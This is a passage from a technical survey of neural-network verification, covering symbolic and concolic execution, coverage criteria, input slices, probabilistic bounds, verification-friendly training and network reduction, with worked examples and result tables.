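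**NeuroSPF** (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) translates networks into Java so that Symbolic PathFinder, an established symbolic execution tool, can analyse them. Members of both the DeepCheck and DeepConcolic teams developed it. The user marks individual inputs as symbolic. In a test on a ten-layer convolutional network with 96 percent accuracy on MNIST, one pixel was symbolic, and NeuroSPF took 54 seconds to find that changing it from 0 to 218 made the network classify an 8 as a 9.

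Most of the engineering went into loading the weights, which is very slow inside Symbolic PathFinder's own virtual machine, so NeuroSPF loads them outside it. This cut the time to run 100 images through a second MNIST network from 40 minutes to 43 seconds. Running 100 images through a 15-layer CIFAR-10 network with 890,000 parameters took 32 minutes, while the unmodified tool did not finish within an hour. The original networks need 0.1 seconds for the same images. These times measure only the overhead of execution, and Usman and colleagues expect that making all inputs symbolic will not scale.

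The user can also make weights symbolic and keep the input fixed. If the weight 3 of y2 in the small network is replaced with an unknown w, the output at (3, 4) is −14 + 5w, so any w ≤ 2.8 moves this input into the other class. The conditions remain linear as long as all the unknown weights are in one layer. Unknown weights in two successive layers are multiplied together, so an LP no longer suffices. Usman and colleagues suggest using symbolic weights to repair networks, but demonstrate only the attack.

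### Recurrent networks and transformers

Recent work uses PyCT, a concolic tester for Python. PyCT replaces a number with a pair, its concrete value and a symbolic expression, and every operation updates both. Yu, Chi and Chen (2024), in *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis*, rewrote the usual network layers as plain Python loops so that PyCT could follow them. They began with one symbolic input value per test case and allowed more wherever the attack failed:

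| Network | Parameters | Success with 1 symbolic value | Success with up to 32 (digits) or 8 (others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, digits | 678 | 4% | 53% |
| Convolutional, digits | 2,418 | 1% | 73% |
| Simple recurrent, digits | 2,282 | 1% | 62% |
| LSTM, digits | 3,050 | 1% | 60% |
| LSTM, share trading | 939 | 83% | 97% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 53,301 | 0% | 0% |

An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps. Each attempt was limited to half an hour for the convolutional networks and an hour for the others.

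Even a single path can take too long to execute symbolically, as the failure on film reviews shows. Each review consists of 500 vectors of 32 numbers, and PyCT builds general symbolic expressions that grow as the network processes them. With ten symbolic values, a run took almost six hours on average. With 100, none of seven reviews got through the network within 12 hours. A fixed list of coefficients, as in DeepCheck, would not grow, but it cannot be used here because LSTMs contain smooth functions.

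Smooth functions have no branches to negate, so Yu and colleagues added artificial ones. Their version of the hyperbolic tangent tests whether its input is 0, at least 3, or at most −3, and then computes the same formula in every case. When the program reaches an exponential, PyCT replaces the symbolic expression with its current concrete value, so later conditions no longer reflect how that value depends on the input. The solver may then propose inputs that do not follow the intended path. This wastes time but produces no false attacks, because PyCT runs every proposed input and compares the labels.

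*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended PyCT to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The transformers it tested are small image classifiers. Most of the branches in their attention layers come from softmax. Softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1, and its usual implementation starts by searching for the largest score. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, PyCT could change one input value and run for up to 900 seconds. The comparison method, differential evolution, uses only the network's outputs and improves a population of candidate changes by recombining them.

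| Network | Parameters | PyCT | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 46 | 4 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 54 | 8 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 40 | 9 |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 11.2 million | 85 | 21 |
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 15.0 million | 75 | 33 |

The numbers include every change of label, even on images the network had already misclassified. Differential evolution also stopped making progress before the time ran out, possibly because it had reached its query limit. Still, on the two-layer transformer, assigning random values to the same pixel succeeded in only 1 to 5 percent of cases, so the solver contributes much more than the choice of pixel.

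Hong and colleagues also changed the order in which PyCT works through its queue. They estimate how strongly the neurons behind each branch influence the prediction, using SHAP values, which average a neuron's effect over many combinations of the other neurons. A branch gets the priority

(1 − α)·log₁₀(influence) − α·log₁₀(path length + 1),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. On the two-layer transformer, with up to 1,800 seconds per image, α = 0.6 raised the number of successes from 56 to 60 compared with first-in-first-out order, and halved the median time from 468 to 230 seconds. But α = 1, which ignores influence completely, also gave 60 successes, with a median of 239 seconds. Using influence alone (α = 0) gave only 40. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from solving short path conditions first. The times also leave out the computation of the SHAP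 values.

### Coverage and correctness

Full neuron coverage can be easy to reach. In the small network, the inputs (8, 0) and (−8, 0) together switch on all seven neurons. With (0, 0) added, every neuron is on for at least one input and off for at least one other. With these three inputs, a tester checking that the output is never positive would see 100 percent coverage and no failures, although (3, 4) produces a positive output.

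Covering every activation pattern would not be enough either. The inputs (3, 2) and (3, 4) have the same pattern but different classes, and each of the 13 patterns contains inputs whose output is not positive. Thirteen tests could cover all the patterns without exposing the violation. A pattern is settled only when an LP has checked all its inputs. Low coverage also does not imply that tests are missing, since some requirements are impossible to meet. In the small network, x1 and x3 almost always switch together, so few of the requirements for sign-sign coverage can be met. Sun and colleagues note that deciding whether a suitable test set exists is NP-complete.

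Coverage can also direct the search away from errors. All the attacks DeepCheck found have the same activation pattern as the original image, so adding them to a test set would not raise neuron coverage.

Sun and colleagues treat coverage as a proxy for confidence in a network's safety. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and a series of studies that tested this assumption, mostly with discouraging results. Li and colleagues found in 2019 that test sets with high coverage reveal errors mainly because their generators look for adversarial inputs. On natural inputs, they found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the misclassification rate. Other studies found only weak correlations between coverage and robustness or fairness. In direct comparisons, gradient-based attacks found more errors than coverage-guided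 generators, and retraining on inputs that increase coverage did not reliably make networks more robust.

Defenders of coverage have responded with other criteria, such as surprise coverage, which measures how far a network's internal activations on a test differ from those on its training data. In a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues, surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial inputs in test sets of equal size, while criteria based on neuron outputs did not. The older criteria are somewhat useful as measures of variety, because neuron coverage increases with the number of different classes in a test set, at least when that number is small. The evidence on surprise coverage is mixed, however. One study found it better than the network's own uncertainty for deciding which tests to run first, while two others found uncertainty better than coverage-based measures. A 2025 study found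 that the correlations between coverage and errors change with the dataset and the size of the test set. Guo and colleagues conclude that new criteria should follow from the goal of the testing, such as robustness or fairness, instead of from the network's structure alone.

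## Restricting the inputs or stopping early

An engine can cover more than single paths without accounting for all of them. It can fully analyze every path through a small part of the input space, follow many paths only part of the way, or explore the paths that inputs take most often.

### Slices of the input space

The simplest way to have fewer paths is to fix most of the inputs. Schlüter does this by placing an extra affine layer in front of the network:

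x = o + z₁u₁ + … + z_r·u_r.

Symbolic execution can be restricted to inputs of the form o + z₁u₁ + … + z_r u_r, where the point o and the directions u₁ to u_r are constants and only z₁ to z_r are unknown. These inputs make up a slice of the input space, which is a line for r = 1 and a plane for r = 2. If the directions are coordinate axes, some input variables stay free and the rest are constant. A direction can also change several variables together. For example, brightening an image raises all its pixels by the same amount, so it needs only one unknown. The engine multiplies the layer that computes the input from z₁ to z_r into the network's first layer. The program keeps its if-statements, but every condition has only r unknowns.

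Setting b = 0 in the small network makes the first-layer sums a, a, −a and −a. The pattern then changes only at a = −6, −1, 0, 1 and 6, so the line b = 0 crosses 6 of the 13 regions. It misses the other seven, which lie above and below the two first-layer lines.

Restricting the inputs to a slice reduces the number of activation patterns far more when the network has many inputs. On any plane through the space of images, a layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 patterns instead of up to 2¹⁰⁰. The number of regions on a slice can still grow exponentially with depth, as it does for the tent map, which has a single input.

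Schlüter suggests using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most, to choose a slice that matters for the data. The slice passes through the average input and extends along the first few of these directions. Real inputs usually lie near the slice rather than on it, so a proof for the slice does not automatically cover them.

A precondition restricts the values the inputs can take without reducing the number of inputs. Schlüter adds it to the program as a series of if-statements, one per inequality, whose else-branches return "undefined". The engine stops following a path when it returns "undefined". If the input distribution is known, the analyst can look for the smallest regions that contain a chosen share of the probability. These regions leave out most of the meaningless inputs.

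### Exact regions on lines and planes

Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, in *SyReNN*, present a tool that computes all the linear pieces of a network on a line segment or a flat polygon without solving any LPs. For a segment, it keeps a list of points, each with its position in the input space and its values in the current layer:

1. The list starts with the two ends of the segment.
2. At an affine layer, the tool applies the layer to every point.
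3. At a ReLU layer, it looks for neighbouring points p and q at which a neuron's sum s has opposite signs. Since s is affine between them, it is zero at p + t(q − p), where t = s(p)/(s(p) − s(q)). The tool inserts this point, and applies the ReLU once it has done this for all neurons.

On the segment from (−8, 0) to (8, 0) in the small network, all four sums in the first layer change sign at (0, 0), so the tool inserts that point. Between (0, 0) and (8, 0), the sum for y1 rises from −2 to 14 and the sum for y2 from −6 to 2. They cross zero at t = 1/8 and t = 3/4, or a = 1 and a = 6. The left half works the same way, giving seven points and six pieces in total.

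For a plane, the tool stores each polygon as a list of its corners in order. A neuron's border is a straight line within the polygon, and a line that cuts through a convex polygon crosses its boundary exactly twice. The tool finds the two crossings from the signs at the corners, adds a corner at each, and splits the polygon in two. A polygon that no border crosses needs no further work in that layer.

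Sotoudeh and colleagues compared their tool, SyReNN, with an LP solver that uses the usual description of regions by inequalities. The solver took over 0.3 seconds to find a single region of an ACAS Xu network, while SyReNN found more than 30,000 regions in about 0.1 seconds. The comparison is unfavourable to LPs because the LP used one unknown per neuron, whereas a star set on a plane needs only two. SyReNN's advantage over a better LP method is probably smaller but still considerable, since the engine of Bak and colleagues took about 1.4 milliseconds per path on one thread and SyReNN took about 3 microseconds per region on 32 cores.

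The image networks below were tested on triangles whose corners are three images, and the ACAS Xu network on eight planes. The N²/2 column gives Hanin and Rolnick's estimate of the average number of patterns in a random network with two inputs.

| Network | Neurons N | Regions on the slice | N²/2 | Processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 30,769 to 38,965 | 45,000 | 0.09 to 0.12 s | – |
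| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 210 | 7,852 | 22,050 | 0.03 s | 0.07 s |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 1,610 | 460,236 | 1.3 million | 5.4 s | 1.8 s |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 665,990 | 4.5 million | 78 s | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 430,502 | 6.5 million | 9.1 s | 4.0 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 × 100 | 410 | 37,682 | 84,050 | 0.13 s | 0.17 s |
| CIFAR-10, 9 × 200 | 1,810 | 1,523,301 | 1.6 million | 25 s | 4.7 s |
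| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 295,888 | 4.5 million | 20 s | 1.9 s |

All the counts are below the estimate, although the estimate is for random weights and these networks are trained. The algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, but Sotoudeh and colleagues did not encounter this in practice.

Slices also allow stronger statements about single pixels than DeepCheck's, which hold for only one path. Varying one pixel moves the image along a line, and SyReNN can find every region on that line. Varying two pixels moves it within a square. If each square took 0.03 seconds, as the triangle did for the smallest MNIST network, checking all 306,936 pairs of pixels for one image would take about two and a half hours.

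The method does not extend well beyond planes. Sotoudeh and colleagues describe a version for any number of dimensions, but it must track all the lower-dimensional faces of every region, which they found too slow. Rounding errors are easier to interpret than when regions are described by inequalities, since they only shift the corners slightly. An analyst who needs certainty can repeat the calculation with exact fractions. Rounding outwards, as in interval propagation, does not work here because it would give the flat polygon some thickness in the other dimensions.

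### What slices are used for

For ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and colleagues fixed the speeds and the other aircraft's heading, and plotted the network's advice for every position of the other aircraft. The map shows that when the other aircraft is in one area behind and to the left, the network recommends a weak left turn towards it. DeepPoly, which computes linear bounds, took about 27 seconds on a grid of 25 × 25 boxes and left most of the interesting area undecided. A grid of 100 × 100 boxes took about seven minutes and still gave an imprecise map.

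**Explanations.** Integrated gradients measures how much each input contributed to an output. It averages the network's gradient along the line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. The gradient is constant on each linear piece, so the average can be computed exactly as a finite sum. Between (0, 0) and (8, 0), the small network's slope with respect to a is 0 for one unit, −2 for five units and 1 for two, so a contributes 0 − 10 + 2 = −8, which is the whole change in the output. Earlier implementations estimated the average from sample points. These estimates proved too inaccurate when compared with the exact values, and the official implementation adopted a better sampling rule. Computing 100 lines took 21 seconds for a small convolutional network and 616 seconds for a large one.

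**Repairs.** Adding more and more fog to an image moves it along a line. A repair makes a network classify every version correctly if it corrects the network at the ends of the linear pieces without moving those ends. Sotoudeh and colleagues ensure that the ends stay put by giving the network two copies of its weights. One copy decides which neurons are on, and the other determines their values. Changing a single layer of the second copy leaves all the regions in place, and an LP can find the smallest suitable change. For 100 lines with 16,024 points in total, repairing one layer took 18 seconds and lowered accuracy on the original images by 5.9 percentage points. Repairing an earlier layer took 11 minutes and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

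In all these applications, the guarantee covers every input on the slice but none outside it, and it assumes exact arithmetic. For example, the small network's output is never positive on the segment from (−8, 0) to (8, 0), but it is 1 at (3, 4).

A few slices can cover the whole input space when a network has few inputs. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) examined a controller that balances a pendulum and receives only its angle and angular velocity. They computed the exact set of states the pendulum can reach after each step, so their proofs apply to all permitted starting states, but only for a limited number of steps. In tests on three controllers, the method verified significantly more steps than Reluplex in the same time and found a violation in one controller.

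Schlüter's fairness study uses 50 networks that decide on loan applications. Fixing gender to one value at a time leaves two free inputs, few enough to build the complete tree for each value. An analyst can subtract one gender's tree from another's to get the exact difference in score for every combination of the other two inputs. Gender takes only a few values in the data, so the trees together cover all applicants within the permitted ranges.

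### Stopping before the end of a path

An engine can also leave all the inputs unrestricted and postpone part of the execution. Schlüter and Nolte extend the TADS, their decision tree for a network, to a partial TADS, whose leaves may describe a hidden layer instead of the output. Each leaf stores the affine functions computed so far and the number of the next program statement. All leaves share one copy of the program, so an engine needs only that number to find where to resume a path.

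In the program of the small network, the first assignment is statement 1, the tests for x1 to x4 are statements 2 to 5, and the second assignment is statement 6. Schlüter and Nolte give this partial tree as an example:

| Leaf | Stored state | Next statement | Feasible paths below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 on | a + 2b, a − 2b, −a − 2b, −a + 2b | 3 | 8 |
| x1 off, x2 off | 0, 0, −a − 2b, −a + 2b | 4 | 3 |
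| x1 off, x2 on, x3 on | 0, a − 2b, −a − 2b, −a + 2b | 5 | 2 |
| x1 off, x2 on, x3 off | 0, a − 2b, 0, −a + 2b | 5 | 0 |

The last column counts only paths with positive area. To extend the second leaf, the engine looks up statement 4, the test for x3. It replaces the leaf with this test and attaches two new leaves, both numbered 5. If the next statement is an assignment, the engine updates the stored functions without splitting the leaf. It can extend the leaves in any order, and once it has taken them all to the end, the tree computes the same function as the network.

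An unfinished leaf gives the exact values at that point in the program for every input that reaches it, but it does not determine the output. For example, the inputs (3, 2) and (3, 4) both reach the first leaf, but the output is negative for one and positive for the other. An unfinished leaf may also be infeasible, like the fourth one here, which only inputs on the line a + 2b = 0 can reach.

The engine therefore proves a claim about the output only for the finished leaves. For the others, it has to bound the rest of the network, as branch and bound does, or run it on individual inputs. The partial tree saves time and memory if the task concerns only a few paths. Schlüter and Nolte do not prescribe which leaf to extend next, since this depends on the task.

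### Measuring how much has been explored

Fixing the gender input, as the loan study does, makes it possible to compare applicants who differ only in gender. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) points out that passing such a test is not enough for fairness, because a network that never receives the applicant's gender passes automatically. Demographic parity instead compares acceptance rates between groups. A common version requires the rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 0.8 times the rate for the advantaged group. Checking this requires each group's probability of acceptance under a given distribution of applicants.

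Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, compute such probabilities with concolic execution. Their tool, SpaceScanner, quickly rejects inputs whose path it already knows, and calculates how much probability the recorded path conditions cover. Let B be the probability of the inputs shown to violate a property, and G the probability of those shown to satisfy it. The unexplored inputs could all satisfy the property or all violate it, so

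B ≤ probability of a violation ≤ 1 − G.

Suppose the inputs of the small network are uniformly distributed over the square −4 ≤ a ≤ 4, −4 ≤ b ≤ 4, and a violation is a positive output. All 13 paths occur in this square. If the engine explores them in order of their area, the bounds develop as follows:

| Paths explored | Probability covered | Violations found | Bounds on the probability of a violation |
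|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.9% | 0% | 0% to 28.1% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% to 20.1% |
| 6 | 92.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% to 12.0% |
| 13 | 100% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The engine can stop at any time, and the bounds will still be valid. They are certain, whereas a confidence interval from random tests has a small probability of being wrong. Converse and colleagues also warn that statistical estimates may underestimate the effect of rare inputs. However, the bounds stay wide if the probability is spread over very many paths.

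*On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks* (Păsăreanu, Converse and colleagues, 2020) applied the technique to ACAS Xu. Boetius and colleagues report that SpaceScanner took 33 minutes on an ACAS Xu robustness problem, while their own tool, PV, took 21 seconds on average. PV uses branch and bound on boxes of inputs instead of following paths. It adds a box's probability to G if the property certainly holds on the box, or to B if it certainly fails. One box can contain many paths, and its probability is usually much easier to calculate than that of a region with slanted sides.

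Calculating the probability exactly is #P-hard, as is counting regions, even when the inputs are uniformly distributed. PV always gives valid bounds on it, and under mild conditions PV eventually decides whether a probabilistic property holds.

### Searching for likely patterns

SpaceScanner discovers paths by running inputs. Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, look for the most probable activation patterns without running any. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of several. The sums in the first layer then do so too, and the probability that a neuron is on is

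Φ(μ/σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its sum, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For a mixture, one averages this value over the components. If the probability is close to 0 or 1, the algorithm fixes the neuron in its more likely state. It branches only on the uncertain neurons, and repeats the procedure in the next layer for each pattern found so far.

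This is an approximation, because the algorithm does not restrict the distribution to the inputs that take the path. On the path where x1 and x2 are on, the sum for y1 in the small network is 2a − 2. The algorithm would calculate the probability that this sum is positive over all values of a, including negative values, where x1 and x2 are never both on.

Chaudhari and Moura tested the algorithm on an MNIST network with three layers of 16 neurons, whose program has 2⁴⁸ paths. They modelled the images of each digit as one Gaussian and measured how many test images had a pattern in the predicted set:

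| Neurons that branch | Test images covered, by digit | Average |
|---|---|---|
| On with probability 0.4 to 0.6 | 1% to 16% | 6% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 12% to 31% | 18% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 34% to 70% | 44% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 63% to 100% | 83% |

They also limited the number of branching neurons to ten per layer, which still allows up to 2³⁰ patterns. For four digits, the set of patterns from the last setting covered 100 percent of the test images, but other images of these digits may have patterns outside it. These figures were measured on a sample, whereas SpaceScanner's bounds hold with certainty for the assumed distribution.

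The same paper gives an exact formula that could be used to calculate the missing coverage figure. For a given pattern, all the neurons' sums are jointly Gaussian, so the probability of the pattern is the probability that each sum has the required sign. Adding these probabilities over the predicted patterns would give the total probability covered, apart from numerical error. The result would still depend on how well the Gaussians describe real inputs. In a test with 12 neurons and two-dimensional data, the formulas predicted error rates of 14.5 and 8.8 percent for the two classes, compared with 13.1 and 9.8 percent on the data itself.

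### Inputs chosen by an adversary

A probability bound is useful when inputs arise by chance, as with sensor noise or a population of loan applicants. When an adversary chooses the input, its probability does not matter. In the example above, only one input in 24 produces a positive output, but an adversary who knows the network can submit (3, 4). After four paths, the engine has covered 71.9 percent of the probability without finding a violation, and all the violations are in the remaining 28.1 percent.

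Slices have the same weakness. A plane has no volume in a 784-dimensional space, and an attack that changes many pixels at once almost always leaves it. If the tree is only partly explored, an adversary can look for an input that ends in an unfinished leaf. An attacker who follows the gradient moves towards violations whether or not the engine has explored the paths they lie on.

If the network is continuous and the distribution leaves out no part of the input set, a proof that the probability of a violation is exactly zero excludes every violation in the set. If the output is positive at one input, it is also positive at all sufficiently close inputs, and together these have some probability. But to prove that the probability is zero, the engine must account for every path with positive probability, which is the original verification problem.

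## Making networks that have fewer paths

All the measures so far leave the network unchanged. An analyst who controls the training can instead aim for a network with few unstable neurons. If the network is already trained, the analyst can look for a smaller one that is easier to verify and whose proof also holds for the original.

### Penalising unstable neurons

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, a number that measures the network's errors on its training examples. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a term for every ReLU neuron, which depends on the bounds l and u on the neuron's sum:

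−tanh(1 + u·l).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable, u·l is positive, and the penalty lies between −0.76 and −1. If the neuron is unstable, u·l is negative and the penalty can rise to almost 1. A penalty that jumped between two values would give gradient descent no direction for changing the weights.

In the small network with 0.9 ≤ a ≤ 2.5 and −0.4 ≤ b ≤ 0.4, only y1 is unstable. Its bounds are −0.2 and 3, so its penalty is −tanh(0.4) ≈ −0.38. Raising its bias from −2 to −1.8 moves the bounds to 0 and 3.2, which lowers the penalty to −0.76 and leaves one path instead of two. But the output falls by 0.2 wherever a is at least 1. The change lowers the total loss only if the penalty, multiplied by a weight the analyst chooses, falls by more than the errors grow.

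The bounds come from interval propagation, which is fast enough to repeat at every training step. The intervals are often too wide, so the penalty affects some stable neurons as well as every unstable one.

Xiao and colleagues also make the weights sparse (many of them zero) to make the verifier's LPs smaller. They add the absolute values of the weights to the loss (ℓ1 regularisation) and, after training, set all weights below 0.001 in absolute value to zero. In a further step called ReLU pruning, they replace a neuron's ReLU with zero if it is on for less than 10 percent of the training images, and with the identity function if it is off for less than 10 percent.

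The table shows the results of adding these steps one at a time for an MNIST network, where each input pixel could change by up to 0.1 of its range. The verifier used the MILP encoding and had 120 seconds per image, except in the first row, where it had an hour and checked only 100 images.

| Training | Unstable neurons | Average solving time | Images proved robust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
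| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19% | 99.17% |
| + ℓ1 regularisation | 505 | 22 s | 82.17% | 99.00% |
| + small weights set to zero | 503 | 11.7 s | 89.13% | 98.99% |
| + ReLU pruning | 278 | 6.4 s | 91.58% | 98.94% |
| + stability penalty | 101 | 0.5 s | 94.33% | 98.68% |

ℓ1 regularisation removed two thirds of the unstable neurons. One reason is that smaller weights give narrower intervals, since a neuron's interval is as wide as the sum of its incoming ranges, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Then removing small weights hardly changed the number of unstable neurons but almost halved the solving time, so sparsity helps even when the number of possible paths stays the same. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, which tested more than 1,000 networks, also shows mathematically that pruning tightens the bounds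 in the MILP encoding.

The stability penalty made verification 13 times as fast and lowered accuracy by 0.26 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, it lowered accuracy much more, from 50.69 to 40.45 percent. It also cut the number of unstable neurons from 666 to 54 and raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09 to 20.27 percent. The network may nevertheless have become less robust. Counterexamples from the verifier show that at most 22.74 percent of images are robust with the penalty. Without it, the share is between 7.09 and 31.28 percent, a wide range because the verifier ran out of time on many images.

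### Training without bounds

The bounds depend on how much the input is allowed to change, so a network trained with the stability penalty for one size of change may be hard to verify for another. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses no bounds. It compares each layer's sums for a training image with its sums for a slightly changed version, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. A gradient search finds a changed version with low agreement, and training then increases the agreement. Unlike interval bounds, this comparison can miss unstable neurons, because it covers only one changed image at a time.

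The largest MNIST network in their tests had 1.9 million parameters. They trained it for changes of up to 0.3 and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 120 seconds per image:

| Training | Accuracy | Stable / proved, changes up to 0.1 | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability penalty | 99.3% | 48.4% / 86.0% | 4.3% / 1.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Consistency | 99.0% | 92.1% / 96.6% | 68.7% / 46.3% | 52.5% / 0% |
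| Both | 98.8% | 92.8% / 96.6% | 78.9% / 88.5% | 53.8% / 38.9% |

With consistency training alone, more than half the neurons were stable at 0.3, but the verifier still proved nothing. Combining the methods worked best here, but on the smallest network it lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points compared with the stability penalty alone.

The stability penalty can probably do more than this comparison suggests. On a smaller benchmark network named after that method, Liu and colleagues could prove only 3.9 percent of images robust to changes of up to 0.3. Xiao and colleagues proved 80.68 percent robust to changes of the same size, on a network they had also made sparse and pruned.

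Even a tiny network trained for verification can be hard to verify. Most tools at VNN-COMP 2026 failed on the drone controller, which was trained with CT-BaB, a method designed to make proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues note that the benchmark also replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so that verifiers only have to handle ReLUs. A proof therefore applies to this approximation of the drone, and the approximation error needs a separate check.

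These methods do not help with a network already in use. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out that techniques that modify a network to make more neurons stable do not verify the original. The proof is useful only if the analyst deploys the modified network and accepts any loss of accuracy.

### Removing neurons exactly

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) presents REDNet, a tool that shrinks a finished network without changing its output on the inputs to be checked. REDNet first uses CROWN to find stable neurons and deletes the always-off ones. Always-on neurons are harder to remove because simply bypassing them would create connections that skip a layer, which many verifiers do not support.

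Suppose a layer has k always-on neurons and the next layer has n neurons. REDNet replaces the k neurons with n new ones, each computing the combined contribution of the old neurons to one neuron in the next layer. It raises the biases of the new neurons until they are always on, and subtracts the same amounts in the next layer. REDNet starts at the last hidden layer because the output layer is usually small. With ten outputs, for example, hundreds of always-on neurons are replaced by ten, which keeps n small for the previous layer.

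In the small network with 2 ≤ a ≤ 8 and −½ ≤ b ≤ ½, only y2 is unstable. Written without the layer structure, the reduced network is

−2a + 2 + 3·ReLU(a + 2b − 6).

The reduced network matches the original exactly inside the box but is wrong elsewhere. At (−3, 0), for example, it gives 8, while the original gives −4. The tool therefore has to build a new reduced network whenever the analyst moves to inputs outside the box.

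Across 12 image networks, REDNet's reduced versions were on average 10.6 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN became only 1.52 times as fast. The largest network shrank from 286,820 neurons to about 7,207 in 3.5 seconds, and verification became 2.52 times as fast. The gain is modest because REDNet makes the calculations for each subproblem smaller but keeps every unstable neuron, so the number of feasible paths does not change.

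Whether such a reduction stays exact also depends on the verifier. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) uses a relaxation that contains products of neuron values. Deleting always-off neurons causes no problems in this relaxation, but substituting always-on neurons creates products of values from non-adjacent layers. The method replaces these products with linear bounds, which adds an approximation.

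### Merging neurons and splitting them again

Removing unstable neurons too requires allowing the output to change. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) merges neurons so that the output can only increase. If the smaller network never exceeds a limit, neither does the original.

Two neurons in the same layer can merge if their outgoing weights have the same sign and increasing either one moves the final output in the same direction. Many neurons have outgoing weights of both signs, or raise the output through one connection and lower it through another. The method first splits these into up to four copies, each with all the incoming weights but only some of the outgoing ones. Together, the copies compute the same function as before.

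If increasing the two neurons' values raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two weights for each incoming connection, and if it lowers the output, the merged neuron takes the smaller one. Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights. The outputs of an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, so larger incoming weights can only increase the neuron's sum.

In the small network, y2 = ReLU(x1 − 6) and y3 = ReLU(x4 − 6) both raise the output with weight 3. Treating the bias as one more incoming weight, the merged neuron is

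m = ReLU(x1 + x4 − 6), and the new output is −y1 + 6m.

In the box above, the merged network's output is at most 4, which proves that the original never exceeds 4 there. The merged network is too coarse to prove the stronger claim that the original never exceeds −2. The verifier returns a spurious counterexample, the input (8, ½), where the merged network gives 4 but the original gives −5.

The engine uses this input to choose which merge to undo, looking for an original neuron whose value and incoming weights both differ strongly from those of its merged neuron. At (8, ½), y2 and m are both 3 but y3 is 0, so the engine separates y3 from m and verifies again. This restores the original network here, but in a larger network most neurons would stay merged. Each refinement undoes part of the merging, so the process ends when no merged neurons remain, if not before. It is complete if the underlying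 verifier is complete.

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu with Marabou as the verifier and a limit of 20 hours per query. The medians cover only queries that both versions solved:

| Queries | Solved by Marabou | Solved with merging | Median, Marabou | Median with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on the system's own properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 on robustness | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

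Merging was much faster where it worked, but it solved 88 fewer robustness queries. Each failed attempt adds another run of the verifier, on a network that the copies may have made larger. For the 90 property queries, the final networks averaged 385 neurons, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the originals. For the robustness queries, they averaged only 104. Starting with as few neurons as possible, at most four per hidden layer, was almost always faster than stopping the merging early, which surprised Elboher and colleagues.

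Even with merging, the property queries took far longer than nnenum needed for ACAS Xu. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) later added an operation that deletes a neuron outright. To find better refinements, it chooses them by how much accuracy they restore at the spurious counterexample.

### Reductions with an error bound

A proof about a smaller network can apply to the original if the difference between their outputs is bounded, even if the smaller network's output is not always larger. Suppose no score differs by more than τ for any permitted input. In the worst case, the correct label's score is τ lower in the original network and a rival's score is τ higher. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) therefore requires the correct label to win by more than 2τ in the pruned network. With τ = 0.3, a proved margin of 0.7 is enough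 to show that the original network also chooses the correct label, but a margin of 0.5 is not.

A valid τ is hard to find because testing sample inputs cannot establish one. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) places both networks side by side in one larger network, whose last layer subtracts one output from the other, and bounds the result. This requires analyzing the original network too, so it is mainly worthwhile when the analyst can reuse the small network many times, as in a control system that runs its network at every time step.

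*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) merges neurons with similar values and tracks the resulting error in each layer. In one test, the method kept 61 percent of the neurons and reduced the average time per property from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the time for the reduction. The reduced network remains valid when the verifier splits the input set into smaller parts. Its computed output ranges are slightly wider than the original network's, so verifying a property that holds by a narrow margin may require the original network.

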